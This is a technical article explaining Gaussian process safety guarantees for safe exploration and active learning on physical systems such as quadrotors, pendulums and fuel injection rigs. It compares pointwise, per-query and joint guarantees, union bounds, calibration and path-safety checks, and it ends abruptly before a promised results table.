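# Safe exploration with Gaussian process models: pointwise and joint safety guarantees

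## What a Gaussian process safety guarantee says

Safe exploration is the problem of learning about a system by trial without ever running a trial that harms it. The learner repeatedly picks a setting, runs the system and takes a noisy measurement. Some settings are unsafe, and nobody knows beforehand exactly which. Many methods rely on a Gaussian process (GP), a probability model over functions that gives a mean and a standard deviation at every setting and is updated with data. The learner uses these two numbers to decide which untried settings it may run, with a probabilistic guarantee of safety. Some guarantees bound the risk of the next trial only, while others cover a whole path, or every point of a region in every round. These guarantees look similar when written down, but the number of measurements they require can differ several-fold.

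Controller tuning is the standard example. A controller is the rule that turns sensor readings into motor commands, and it usually contains a handful of numbers, called gains, that an engineer sets by experiment. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026) reviews 110 hardware studies that use Bayesian optimization to set them. In this search method, a probabilistic model, nearly always a GP, guides the choice of the next experiment. The review distinguishes constrained optimization, where only the final setting has to respect the limits, from safe optimization, where every setting tried must do so because a violation can damage the machine.

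Trials are also scarce, because every query runs on the physical plant and hundreds or thousands of exploratory trials cost too much (Wang, 2024, *Safe Bayesian Optimization for Complex Control Systems via Additive Gaussian Processes*). Staying close to a setting that works does not by itself keep a trial safe. In *Bayesian Optimization Parameter Tuning Framework for a Lyapunov Based Path Following Controller* (2025), a robot vehicle became unstable in its second and third trials even though its controller gains were close to the hand-tuned baseline.

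### A quadrotor that must not crash

Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016), in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, tuned the flight controller of a small quadrotor in this way. Their first controller had two gains, one for how hard the vehicle corrects a position error and one for damping. In each trial, they commanded a one-metre step and scored five seconds of flight. They deliberately included gains certain to crash the vehicle in the search range, and started from a single setting known to be stable but poor. They counted a setting as safe if its score stayed above a floor tied to the starting setting's score. None of the settings the algorithm tried in 30 trials scored below the floor.

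The same method failed with a second, nonlinear controller. The floor now applied only to tracking error, so the search moved towards aggressive settings that follow the reference closely but amplify sensor noise, and the experiment ended in a serious crash. Berkenkamp and colleagues then limited the angular velocity to 0.5 radians per second, and the search stopped short of the dangerous region. A GP guarantee covers only the quantity that the engineer chose as the safety function, so it does not protect against dangers which that function leaves out.

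An input x (here, a choice of gains) is safe when f(x) is at least h, where f is the safety function and h is a threshold. For the angular-velocity limit, f(x) is 0.5 minus the highest angular velocity during the flight, and h is 0. The learner does not know f, but it has noisy measurements of f and an initial safe set of one or more inputs known to be safe.

### From measurements to a certified setting

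A GP starts from a kernel k(x, x′), which states how strongly the values of f at two inputs vary together. Berkenkamp and colleagues used a Matérn kernel,

k(x, x′) = κ² (1 + √3 r) exp(−√3 r),

where κ is the standard deviation of f(x) before any data and r is the distance between the inputs divided by a lengthscale. One lengthscale apart, the two values have a correlation of 0.48. At three lengthscales it has dropped to 0.03. The lengthscale therefore fixes how far a measurement carries, and a short one is the cautious choice.

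Each measurement is yᵢ = f(xᵢ) + εᵢ, with independent Gaussian noise of variance s². After n measurements, and with a prior mean of zero, the model gives at every input x the posterior mean and variance

μ(x) = kₙ(x)ᵀ (K + s²I)⁻¹ y

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − kₙ(x)ᵀ (K + s²I)⁻¹ kₙ(x).

The vector kₙ(x) holds the covariances between x and the measured inputs, K holds the covariances among the measured inputs, I is the identity matrix, and y holds the measurements. The measured values affect the mean but not the standard deviation σ(x), which depends on where the learner measured.

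The safety test subtracts a number β of standard deviations from the mean, and certifies x when

μ(x) − βσ(x) ≥ h.

The inputs that pass form the safe set, and β is the confidence width. (Several papers write this factor as the square root of β.) A larger β makes the safe set smaller. For example, suppose κ is 1, the noise standard deviation is 0.1, h is zero, and the learner has made one measurement, with value 1. A quarter of a lengthscale away, the Matérn kernel gives a mean of 0.92 and a standard deviation of 0.38. The lower bound there is 0.16 with β = 2, so the input passes, but −0.56 with β = 3.89, so it fails. The certified region extends 0.31 lengthscales from the measured input with β = 2 and 0.14 with β = 3.89.

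The guarantee also depends on the noise model. Most theorems in this field assume sub-Gaussian noise, meaning noise whose extreme values are at least as rare as a Gaussian's. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) simulated heavy-tailed noise that varied in strength across the inputs, and the classic algorithms ran unsafe settings.

### Steepness, roughness and information

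A finite set of measurements gives information about f at untried inputs only if f is regular in some way. The simplest assumption is a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how fast f can change: |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L · distance(x, x′). If f is 0.1 above the threshold at some input and L is 2, every input within a distance of 0.05 is safe. A global Lipschitz constant holds on the whole domain, while a local one holds on a stated part of it and is often smaller.

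Each kernel has its own function space, the reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), and a bound on a function's norm in that space limits both its size and its roughness. The basic members of the space are weighted sums of kernel bumps, f(x) = Σ αᵢ k(x, xᵢ), with squared norm ΣΣ αᵢαⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ). Large functions have large norms, and so do functions that wiggle faster than the lengthscale, because such wiggles require large weights of alternating sign on neighbouring bumps. An RKHS norm bound B is an assumed upper limit on the norm. A function with norm at most B never exceeds Bκ in absolute value, where κ is the prior standard deviation, so B = 4 rules out values beyond four prior standard deviations.

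The information gain γ is the most information about f that n measurements can give under the kernel, over all choices of inputs. In *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009) compute the information in a set of measurements as ½ log det(I + K/s²). For the angular-velocity limit, Berkenkamp and colleagues set κ to 0.25 and the noise standard deviation to 0.1. Eleven measurements at one input then give about 2.1 units of information, compared with 10.9 units for eleven measurements at inputs too far apart to be correlated. A bounded domain has room for only a limited number of inputs that far apart, so for common kernels γ grows more and more slowly with n. Rougher function classes have a larger γ because each measurement is informative about a smaller region around its input.

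### What the failure probability covers

Every guarantee comes with a failure probability δ, an upper bound on the probability that the guarantee fails. The interpretation of δ depends on what is guaranteed. Under a pointwise guarantee, the probability that f(x) lies below its lower bound is at most δ for a single input x at a single time. Under a joint guarantee, all inputs in a set are safe, or correctly bounded, at once with probability at least 1 − δ.

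A guarantee can be joint over inputs, so that the lower bound is correct across the whole domain; over rounds, so that δ bounds the probability of failure over the entire run rather than in each trial; and over several constraints, such as a tracking limit together with an angular-velocity limit. The theorem behind the quadrotor experiments is joint in all three respects. However, the experiments used a constant β of 2, which Berkenkamp and colleagues note roughly bounds the failure probability only per iteration.

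Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification*, prove a guarantee that is joint within each round of an experiment but not across rounds. They tuned two gains of a Furuta pendulum, a pendulum mounted on a rotating arm, over a grid of 10,201 settings. In each round, their bounds hold for the reward and both constraints at every grid point with probability at least 90%. (A further 0.1% failure probability allows for unlucky draws in the random sampling used to compute the bounds.) Over the 20 rounds of the experiment, the permitted failure probabilities add up to 200%, so the theorem places no limit on the risk of the whole run. The pendulum stayed within its limits throughout, which is less surprising than that sum suggests, because bounds can fail at a setting that nobody runs and successive rounds share most of their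 data.

Adding up failure probabilities in this way uses the union bound, which says that the probability of at least one of several failures is at most the sum of their probabilities. *Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part I)* (Geng and Xie, 2019) describes how to use it to turn a joint requirement into individual ones. δ is split into shares, one per requirement, and each requirement may fail with probability at most its share. All the requirements then hold together with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever the dependence between the failures. This also works for a run with no fixed end. Srinivas and colleagues give round t the share 6δ/(π²t²), and these shares sum to δ over infinitely many rounds. Geng and Xie also mention merging all constraints into a single worst-case constraint. This is awkward for a GP because the minimum of several Gaussian quantities is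 not Gaussian, so the formulas above do not apply to it.

### Random function or fixed function

The meaning of the guarantee also depends on what is random. In the Bayesian, or random-function, reading, f is a draw from the GP prior, and probability is over f and the noise. Given the data, f(x) is normally distributed with mean μ(x) and standard deviation σ(x), so it lies below μ(x) − βσ(x) with probability 1 − Φ(β), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. For β = 1.645, this probability is 5%.

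In the fixed-function, or frequentist, reading, the machine has one unknown f, and only the noise is random. The guarantee must hold for every f that the assumptions allow, usually every f with RKHS norm at most B. Berkenkamp and colleagues note that an adversary could pick the function. Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe (2021), in *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression*, argue that robust control needs this reading because the engineer must design a controller that works for one particular system.

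The same β can have very different failure probabilities under the two readings. With κ still 0.25 and a noise standard deviation of 0.1, consider one measurement at an input where f is −1, four prior standard deviations below the prior mean. The GP formula multiplies the measurement by 0.86, which shrinks it towards zero. At β = 1.645 the lower bound then averages −1.015, just below the true value, and noise pushes it above the true value in 43% of repetitions. Averaged over functions drawn from the prior, the failure rate is exactly 5%, because the prior almost never produces a value so extreme. But a norm bound of B = 4 permits such a value, so valid widths for the fixed-function reading depend on B, and usually on the information gain too.

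In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) note that the posterior standard deviation σ(x) measures uncertainty at one point under a Bayesian model, whereas SafeOpt, the best-known safe optimization algorithm, requires bounds that hold for a fixed function at all inputs and times. They also consider B, the bound on the function's RKHS norm, very hard to derive from what an engineer knows about a machine. The random-function reading requires no B, but its prior must be right. It also makes an unknown lengthscale easier to handle, because one can put a prior on the lengthscale and update it with data. According to *Gaussian Process Uniform Error Bounds with Unknown Hyperparameters for Safety-Critical Applications* (2021), no equally direct way is evident in the frequentist setting, where the function is fixed. Neither assumption is simply weaker than the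 other. With a Matérn kernel, a function drawn from the GP has an infinite RKHS norm with probability one, so no finite B covers it.

### The price of a joint guarantee

The random-function reading makes the cost of joint safety easy to compute. Take the quadrotor's angular-velocity limit, with its noise standard deviation of s = 0.1, and suppose that some setting clears the limit by a margin of m = 0.05. Margins in the real experiment were about this small, since the step manoeuvre is hard to fly at much less than 0.4 radians per second. If the learner repeats the measurement n times at this setting, the mean settles near the true value and the standard deviation shrinks to about s/√n. The lower bound reaches the threshold when βs/√n equals m, which gives

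n ≈ β² s² / m².

The number of measurements needed to show that a setting is safe grows with the square of β. Halving the setting's margin from the safety threshold quadruples that number, and no number of measurements is enough for a setting exactly on the threshold to pass reliably.

For a 5% failure probability at this one setting, β is 1.645 and n is 11. If 1,000 settings must all be correctly bounded with a total failure probability of 5%, the union bound allows each setting 0.005%. That requires β = 3.89 and 61 measurements at a setting with this margin, about 5.6 times as many. The full GP formulas with κ = 0.25 give the same numbers of measurements if the average reading equals the true value. The table extends the calculation to two limits and to a run of 200 rounds, always dividing the failure probability equally.

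| What must hold at once, with failure probability 5% | Number of events | β | Measurements at one setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| One setting, one limit, one round | 1 | 1.645 | 11 |
| 1,000 settings | 1,000 | 3.89 | 61 |
| 1,000 settings, two limits | 2,000 | 4.06 | 66 |
| 1,000 settings, two limits, 200 rounds | 400,000 | 5.16 | 107 |

Going from one event to a thousand multiplies the data needed by 5.6, but going from a thousand to 400,000 less than doubles it, because Gaussian tails fall so steeply that β grows only like the square root of the logarithm of the number of events. Extending a guarantee that already covers every input to cover every round as well therefore takes a fairly modest increase in data. Even so, 61 repetitions at a single setting is twice the number of trials in the whole first quadrotor experiment, so a learner on real hardware also has to rely on measurements at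 neighbouring settings.

The same arithmetic also gives the joint probability of safety for a learner that keeps β small. Suppose 100 states have independent errors, and each passes the test at β = 2 with its lower bound exactly on the threshold. Each state is safe with probability 97.7%, but all 100 are safe with probability 0.977¹⁰⁰, or about 10%. A learner that visits all of them therefore has about a 90% chance of meeting at least one unsafe state, even though each certificate was valid on its own.

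Independent errors are the bad case, and they are unrealistic under a GP. On a grid of 1,000 points over the unit interval, with a Matérn lengthscale of 0.1, neighbouring values have a prior correlation above 0.999. If the lower bound fails at one point, it will very probably fail at the next, and the union bound counts this one failure many times. The union bound is almost exact for 1,000 independent states, where it gives a width of 3.89 and the exact width is 3.88. If the states instead fell into 20 groups whose members fail only together, a width of 2.81 would be enough, and 32 measurements would be needed instead of 61. In the example with 100 states, positive correlation raises the probability that all are safe from 10% towards 97.7%, its value when all the errors coincide. A finer grid makes the union bound more conservative, because each added point reduces every point's share of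 the allowed failure probability even though f has not changed.

Tokmak and colleagues found the same waste in a different technique. They draw random functions from their model and use the envelope of the draws as upper and lower bounds. For a grid of 1,000 points, the theorem based on the number of grid points required 21,338 draws, of which only 41 touched the envelope anywhere. With a second theorem, based on the number of draws that touch the envelope, 674 draws were enough for the same guarantee (1,877 including discarded attempts), and the envelope was tighter over most of the domain.

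## Safe active learning: each query checked separately

A learner that only has to keep its own trials safe can make do with much less than a joint guarantee over all settings. Its bounds have to be valid only at the settings it runs, which may be a hundred out of many thousands. Work on safe active learning relies on this. In active learning, each measurement is chosen for how much it should improve a model, so that fewer measurements are enough. For example, an engineer may want to know how a petrol engine's emissions depend on its inputs, when some combinations of inputs overheat the engine. The model has to be accurate wherever the machine can run safely, whereas controller tuning looks for one good setting.

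### How the learner picks a query

Schreiter and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Active Learning with Gaussian Processes*, trained a GP classifier to separate safe inputs from unsafe ones. They chose measurements by differential entropy, which is large where the model is uncertain about the outcome. They proved an upper bound on the probability of failure and tested the method on balancing an inverted pendulum.

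Zimmer, Meister and Nguyen-Tuong (2024) use two GP regression models instead of a classifier in *Safe Active Learning for Time-Series Modeling with Gaussian Processes*, a corrected version of their 2018 conference paper. One models the quantity the engineer wants to predict, and the other models the safety function f, whose value shows both whether an input is safe and how close it is to the limit. One machine they study is a high-pressure fuel injection system, whose pressure must stay below 18 megapascals. For a measured pressure ψ, the safety value is 1 − exp((ψ − 18)/λ), where λ sets how steeply the value falls near the limit. The value is at least zero exactly when the pressure is within the limit, so the threshold h is 0.

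In each round, the learner updates both models and discards every input whose posterior probability of being safe is too low. An input x stays in the running if

P(f(x) ≥ h | data) = Φ((μ(x) − h)/σ(x)) ≥ 1 − α,

where α is the tolerated probability that this one query is unsafe. Solving for the mean gives μ(x) − βσ(x) ≥ h with β = Φ⁻¹(1 − α), which is the safety test of the previous section. A tolerance of 5% corresponds to β = 1.645. A tolerance of 50% corresponds to β = 0, so an input passes as soon as its mean reaches the threshold. *Safe Active Learning for Gaussian Differential Equations* (2024) recommends choosing the required probability by the harm at stake, lower if a violation only causes a delay and higher if it can wreck the machine.

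Among the remaining inputs, the learner runs the one with the highest entropy under the first model. The entropy of a normal distribution is ½ log(2πeσ²), so this is simply the input with the largest standard deviation. (Zimmer and colleagues query short ramps of five points rather than single inputs, and require all five points to be safe at once with probability above 1 − α.)

This rule tends to pick inputs at the edge of the safe set. The earlier example had a prior standard deviation of 1, a noise standard deviation of 0.1, a threshold of zero and a single measurement of 1. With α = 5%, the certified region extends 0.38 lengthscales from the measured input. The standard deviation grows with distance, so if both models use the same kernel, the next query is exactly on the edge, where the probability of being unsafe is the full 5% allowed.

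### Splitting the failure probability over the queries

Suppose the learner will make N queries, and the probability that at least one of them is unsafe must be at most δ. Zimmer and colleagues limit each query's probability of being unsafe to α = δ/N, and their Theorem 1 shows that this is enough if the GP is calibrated. Calibrated means that, for every ν, the true value lies within ν standard deviations of the mean as often as a normal distribution implies, for example 95% of the time for ν = 1.96.

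For the proof, let xₜ be the query in round t, and let Dₜ₋₁ be all the data the learner has before making that query.

1. Dₜ₋₁ determines xₜ, and xₜ passed the test, so P(f(xₜ) < h | Dₜ₋₁) ≤ α.
2. This holds for every possible Dₜ₋₁, so it also holds on average: P(f(xₜ) < h) ≤ α.
3. By the union bound, P(f(xₜ) < h for some t ≤ N) ≤ Nα = δ.

The queries need not have equal shares of the failure probability. *Failure-averse Active Learning for Physics-constrained Systems* (2021) contains the same proof with a separate failure probability for each query, and *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning* (2026) applies a union bound to a failure probability δₜ for each time step of a running process. With δ = 5% and the shrinking shares that Srinivas and colleagues use for open-ended runs, the hundredth query requires β = 4.52. If the run were fixed at 100 queries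 from the start, β would be 3.29, so the open-ended run needs almost twice as much data for the same margin.

The shares may even depend on the data, as long as they add up to at most δ in every possible run, because the first line of the proof already conditions on the data. This is useful when the safe set runs empty. Fébba, Callahan and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Reliability Qualification of Ga2O3-based diode sensors via Safe Active Learning*, tested a gallium-oxide diode at 350 to 550 °C and up to 800 parts per million of hydrogen. Their safety function is the ratio of forward to reverse current, which drops as the diode degrades. The diode ages during the experiment, so a condition that was safe yesterday may fail the test today. If no condition passes, their algorithm lowers β, and if that does not help, it re-measures the most recent safe condition. In a noise-free simulation,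 the queries stayed inside the true safe region for the whole first phase. (A second phase deliberately lowers the threshold to study degradation.)

Lowering β is compatible with Theorem 1 only if the learner counts the extra risk toward the total. A single query at β = 2 has a failure probability of up to 2.3%, which is almost half of a 5% limit for the entire run.

### Why adaptive choice does not break the bound

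When the unknown function is treated as random, the first line of the proof holds even though the learner searches thousands of inputs for one that passes the safety check. This search favours inputs that look safe because of noise, but the posterior already corrects for that.

Suppose 1,000 settings have independent values drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The learner measures each setting once, with noise of the same standard deviation, and picks the setting with the highest reading. That reading averages about 4.6, and half of that is noise. The posterior mean is half the reading, or about 2.3 on average, and the true values of settings picked this way also average about 2.3. Knowing which setting the learner picked adds no information, because the posterior for f is already conditioned on all 1,000 readings, and those readings determine the choice.

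The learner can therefore choose queries by any rule based on its data, and it doesn't need a guarantee over the whole region to keep them safe. The argument depends on f being random. If f were fixed and equal to 0 at all 1,000 settings, the 95% lower bound at the setting with the highest reading would almost always be above the true value. This is why methods for fixed functions use bounds that hold at every input at once.

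Zimmer and colleagues are not entirely clear about which reading they use. In their appendix, they call the safety function deterministic and treat its value at a query as random only because the choice of query depends on noisy data. Under that reading, the first line of the proof does not follow from the GP formulas, so the calibration premise has to justify it. The premise must then hold at the inputs the learner chooses, and a model that is calibrated on average over all inputs could still be overconfident there.

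### What the guarantee costs and what it leaves out

For N = 100 queries and δ = 0.05, each query may be unsafe with probability at most α = 0.0005. The confidence width β doubles from 1.645 to 3.29, which quadruples the data needed at a given margin. In the quadrotor setting of the previous section, the learner needs 44 measurements instead of 11. The learner must also take smaller steps. In the example with one measurement, the certified region extends 0.18 lengthscales instead of 0.38.

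A joint guarantee for 1,000 settings in each of the 100 rounds would require β = 4.89 and 96 measurements at the same setting, and a finer grid would increase both numbers. The per-query guarantee depends only on how many settings the learner runs, not on the grid.

Checking each query separately gives no guarantee about the certified region as a whole. Each certified input may be unsafe with probability up to α, so even at α = 0.0005, 10,000 certified inputs may include five unsafe ones on average. These do no damage during learning if the learner never runs them. But if an engineer takes the final safe set as the machine's permitted operating range, somebody will eventually run them too. Releasing the whole region for use therefore requires a joint guarantee, while operating the machine at one further setting is just another query and uses one more share of δ.

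The per-query guarantee also does not imply that the safe set will grow. Zimmer and colleagues prove a separate result about learning speed. For single-input queries, the average posterior variance at the chosen inputs is at most a constant times γ/n, where γ is the information gain. For their kernel, γ grows only like a power of log n, so the average variance tends to zero. This holds even when the safe set changes between rounds, but it concerns only the inputs certified at the time, so a learner could become very certain about a small region and never leave it. In *Global Safe Sequential Learning via Efficient Knowledge Transfer* (2024), which studies problems whose safe inputs form several separate regions, ordinary safe active learning did not jump between regions, while methods that transferred knowledge from related tasks did.

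### How often the queries were unsafe

Zimmer and colleagues first tested their method on a simulated system with four inputs, starting from 10 safe ramps. Without the safety constraint, more than 40% of the learner's choices were unsafe on average over five repetitions. For the injection system, they started with 25 ramps around a safe point picked by an expert, and the learner then planned 250 more. They also repeated this experiment five times.

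Zimmer and colleagues set the tolerance in the injection experiment to α = 0.5, apparently reduced from 0.8 when they corrected the evaluation. For a 5% failure probability over 250 ramps, Theorem 1 requires α = 0.0002. With α = 0.5, Nα is 125, so the theorem gives no bound on the probability of a violation, and only the expected number of unsafe ramps is bounded, at 125. This loose setting makes sense because the system interrupts a ramp when the pressure exceeds the limit, so a violation usually wastes one ramp without damaging the machine. Zimmer and colleagues treat α as a way to trade safety for exploration speed, and plot both the model error and the share of unsafe ramps against it. They point out that demanding complete certainty would keep the learner in its initial region forever.

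Li, Rakitsch and Zimmer (2022), in *Safe Active Learning for Multi-Output Gaussian Processes*, report exact violation rates. Their target model covers several outputs jointly, so measuring one pollutant also improves the prediction of another. They used α = 0.05 for every query and did not divide it by the number of queries. They ran 30 repetitions on each of three data sets: a simulated system with one input, functions drawn from a GP, and recordings from a petrol engine. On the engine data, the learner modelled hydrocarbons and oxygen in the exhaust while keeping a temperature below a limit that about a fifth of the recorded points exceed. It started with 48 emission measurements and made 59 more.

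| Data set | Safe queries, informative choice | Safe queries, random choice among certified inputs | Safe queries, no constraint | Certified inputs that are truly safe, late in the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-input simulation | 96.2% | 99.1% | 26.8% | 99.0% |
| Functions drawn from a GP | 98.8% | 99.7% | 78.3% | 99.8% |
| Petrol engine | 99.2% | 98.8% | 85.6% | 98.4% |

All the constrained learners stayed within the 5% tolerance. In the one-input simulation, the informative rule came closest to that limit, with four times as many unsafe queries as random choice among certified inputs. This is expected, since the rule tends to pick inputs near the edge of the safe set. Without the constraint, only 27% of its queries in that simulation were safe, although 42% of the search interval is safe, so seeking uncertainty was more dangerous than picking inputs at random from the whole interval.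 The last column of the table shows the unsafe points left in the certified region, which made up 1.6% of that region on the engine.

A low violation rate per query can still mean frequent violations per run. On the engine, a rate of 0.8% over 59 queries means about one unsafe query every two runs. If the violations were independent, 37% of runs would contain at least one. To reduce that share to below 5% with Theorem 1, Li and colleagues would have needed α = 0.00085, or β = 3.14, which would require 3.6 times as much data at a given margin.

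Choosing informative inputs saved measurements. On the engine, the learner reached a prediction error of 1.0 (in normalised units) with 54 emission measurements, including the initial 48. It needed 63 when it modelled each output separately, and several hundred when it chose at random among the certified inputs.

### Is the model calibrated?

Theorem 1 assumes that the initial data are enough to make the GP's uncertainty correct. This is a strong assumption, because the learner starts with a few measurements from a small safe region and uses them to judge inputs outside it. A NeurIPS reviewer asked how Zimmer and colleagues had chosen the numbers 10 and 25 in their experiments, which match their counts of initial ramps. For the number of initial measurements required, they cite a lower bound by Schreiter and colleagues. The location of the measurements also matters, because 25 ramps around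 one point contain little information about whether the function becomes steeper further away.

Dividing δ among many queries makes the guarantee more sensitive to this assumption. Suppose the true uncertainty is 1.5 times the model's standard deviation. At β = 1.645, the failure probability rises from 5% to 13.6%, less than a threefold increase. At β = 3.29, it rises from 0.05% to 1.4%, a factor of 28. A run of 100 queries would then contain up to 1.4 unsafe queries on average instead of 0.05.

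Calibration is also hard to check that far out in the tail. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.05% takes about 6,000 independent test points with no failures, far more than these experiments collect. The engine runs of Li and colleagues contain about 1,770 queries, with about 14 violations where a 5% tolerance allows 88. That is good evidence that their model was cautious enough at β = 1.645, but much weaker evidence about β = 3.29. The engine test was also easier than a real start-up in one respect, because they drew the initial points at random from the data.

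In practice, researchers make the model pessimistic. Zimmer and colleagues gave their safety model a prior mean of −2 and a standard deviation of 1, so an input far from all data has a 2.3% probability of being safe. Li and colleagues instead used a prior that favours a large kernel variance. In their engine experiment, the prior mean was 0 and the temperature limit was 1, so with a prior standard deviation below 0.61 the model would certify inputs far from all data at α = 5%. They also averaged predictions over 100 sampled sets of kernel parameters, because a single best fit can be overconfident when data are scarce. These choices violate exact calibration, but the proof only requires the lower bound to fail with probability at most α, so errors towards caution do not reduce safety.

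Another option is to widen the standard deviation directly. *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning* includes an optional calibration factor of at least 1 that multiplies the posterior variance. If the standard deviation is too small by a factor of 1.5, correcting it requires a calibration factor of 1.5² = 2.25 and about 2.25 times as many measurements at a given margin.

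Li, Toussaint and colleagues (2025), in *Amortized Safe Active Learning for Real-Time Data Acquisition*, remove the GP from the experiment because updating it and searching for the best safe query can take too long on a fast machine. They train a neural network in advance on functions simulated from GP priors, with an objective that rewards informative queries and takes safety into account. During the experiment, the network proposes each query in a single pass. The method does not compute the probability that the proposed query is safe, so the first line of the proof no longer applies. Safety depends on how well the network learned to avoid unsafe inputs in simulation and on whether the simulated functions resemble the real machine.

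## Trajectories: a path that must be safe along its whole length

On many machines, an experiment is a movement rather than a single setting. For example, a test bench ramps an engine from one operating point to another, or a robot drives along a route. One unsafe moment makes the whole experiment unsafe, so the guarantee has to hold jointly over all points of the path.

Let the path be a curve τ(t) through the input space, with t running from 0 to 1. The posterior GP gives a mean μₜ and a standard deviation σₜ at each point of the path, and a covariance between any two points. The probability that the path is unsafe is

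P_unsafe = P(f(τ(t)) < h for at least one t | data).

The learner runs the path only if P_unsafe is at most a tolerance α. (A run contains many paths, so α has to be a share of δ, as it was for single queries.)

For a single point, this probability is one value of Φ. For m points, it is the integral of an m-dimensional Gaussian density over the region where all m values are at least h. The values are correlated, so the integral doesn't split into m separate factors, and it has no closed form in general. Optimization researchers call a requirement on the probability that several conditions all hold a joint chance constraint, and a requirement on the probability of a single condition an individual chance constraint. Geng and Xie note that computing the probability in a joint constraint is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast as the number of conditions grows. They suggest that simulation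 may be the only general method.

### Fifty steps at 99%

The simplest check tests the path at a finite number of steps and adds up the failure probabilities. Suppose a path has 50 steps and each is safe with probability 99%. The union bound then guarantees only that the whole path is safe with probability at least 50%. As with the 100 states in the first section, the actual probability depends on the correlation between the errors.

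| Errors at the 50 steps | Probability that the whole path is safe |
|---|---|
| Unknown dependence (union bound) | at least 50% |
| Independent | 60.5% |
| Smooth, over a path of five lengthscales | at least 93.7% |
| Fully dependent | 99% |

The third row uses Rice's formula, which gives the expected number of times a smooth random curve crosses a level. It assumes that the mean is β standard deviations above the threshold all along the path. It also assumes that the standardised error (f − μ)/σ has a squared-exponential correlation, exp(−r²/2) at a distance of r lengthscales. For a path of T lengthscales,

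P_unsafe ≤ 1 − Φ(β) + (T/2π) exp(−β²/2).

The first part is the probability that the path starts unsafe, and the second is the expected number of later crossings into the unsafe range. With β = 2.33 and T = 5, they are 1% and 5.3%. A real posterior is less regular, because the error varies faster near measured inputs, but the formula shows that the risk depends on the path's length in lengthscales, not on the number of steps. The union bound, by contrast, gives no guarantee once the learner checks 100 steps.

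The union bound works better when the path comes close to the limit only briefly, because the steps can have unequal shares of the tolerance. If three steps have a margin of 3.5 standard deviations and the other 47 have at least 5, the violation probabilities sum to 0.07%, so the path passes at a tolerance of 0.1%.

### Sampling whole paths

Monte Carlo sampling takes the correlations into account. The learner draws M samples of f from the posterior, each at the same m points along the path, and counts how many fall below the threshold at one or more points. Zimmer and colleagues checked their engine ramps this way. Preparing to sample takes about m³ operations and each sample takes about m² more, so for large M the number of operations is proportional to M.

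Strict tolerances require many samples because unsafe paths are rare among the draws. To estimate a failure probability of 10% with a standard error one tenth as large, the learner needs 900 samples. For a probability of 0.1%, it needs about 100,000. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) compares sampling with an analytic approximation for checking single steps of a controller. At 99% confidence, 5,000 samples supported a safety probability of about 99.9% per step, but drawing enough samples to support 99.99% would have taken too long. That would require about 46,000 samples if none were unsafe.

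Tebbe, Zimmer and colleagues (2024), in *Efficiently Computable Safety Bounds for Gaussian Processes in Active Learning*, reduce this computation in two ways. The simpler one is to stop sampling early. Their adaptive sampler draws 100 paths, computes a confidence interval for P_unsafe, and doubles the number of samples until the interval lies entirely above or below α. It splits the permitted error across the successive checks, so the probability of a wrong verdict stays below a chosen limit however long the sampling lasts. Clearly safe or unsafe paths need few samples, but a path with P_unsafe almost equal to α could need an unlimited number, so the sampler caps the number of samples and rejects any path that reaches the cap.

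### Bounding the worst point of the path

Their other idea avoids estimating rare events altogether. It relies on the Borell–TIS inequality, which concerns the supremum of a GP, meaning its largest value over a set of inputs. Let Xₜ be a GP with mean zero everywhere on the path. Let v be its largest standard deviation at any point and m̃ the median of its supremum. Then for every u ≥ 0,

P(sup Xₜ > m̃ + u) ≤ 1 − Φ(u/v).

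The supremum of the whole curve therefore has a tail above its median that is no heavier than that of a single Gaussian variable with standard deviation v. Tebbe and colleagues turn this bound into a safety test in four steps.

1. Reject the path if the posterior mean is at or below h at any point, because P_unsafe is then at least 50%.
2. Rescale the error to Xₜ = (μₜ − f(τ(t))) / (μₜ − h). This process has mean zero, and f is below the threshold exactly where Xₜ exceeds 1. Its standard deviation is σₜ/(μₜ − h), so 1/v is the smallest margin on the path, counted in posterior standard deviations.
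3. Draw sample paths, record the largest Xₜ on each, and estimate the median m̃ of these maxima. It must not exceed 1.
4. Set u = 1 − m̃, which gives P_unsafe ≤ 1 − Φ((1 − m̃)/v).

For a one-point path, m̃ is 0 and the bound equals the pointwise failure probability. On a longer path, m̃ is positive and lowers the effective margin.

The median is easy to estimate because half of all samples lie on either side of it. With 400 samples, the value below which about 56% of the maxima fall is an upper limit on the median with 99% confidence, whatever the tolerance α. If P_unsafe were 0.1%, however, the same 400 samples would contain an unsafe path less than half the time. The learner can use the Gaussian shape of the tail to extrapolate from common events to rare ones.

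In the example with 50 steps at β = 2.33 and a path of five lengthscales, the largest standardised error has a median of roughly 1.1. This gives m̃ = 1.1/2.33 = 0.47 and v = 1/2.33 = 0.43, so the bound on P_unsafe is about 11% and the path is safe with probability at least 89%. The union bound gives 50% and Rice's formula 93.7%. To reach 99% for the whole path, the Borell–TIS bound requires β ≈ 3.4 and the union bound 3.54. At 500 steps the union bound requires 4.11, while the β required by the Borell–TIS bound hardly changes.

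An older version of the inequality uses the mean of the supremum and has the weaker tail exp(−u²/2v²). At u = 3.09v, this bound is 0.84%, compared with 0.1% for the median version. Tebbe and colleagues compared the versions on a one-dimensional function with 21 measurements, using a million sampled paths as the reference. The median version was close to the reference, while the exponential versions were much too large in the tail.

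The bound can still reject a safe path, so their preferred method applies both tests to the same samples. It accepts a path as soon as either test shows that the path is safe, but uses only direct counting to reject one early.

### What the faster checks achieved

Tebbe and colleagues gave each method the same computing time and counted how many rounds of active learning it completed. They ran the methods on a standard two-dimensional test function, with paths checked at five points, and on the fuel injection system that Zimmer and colleagues had studied. The table gives averages over ten runs at α = 0.1%.

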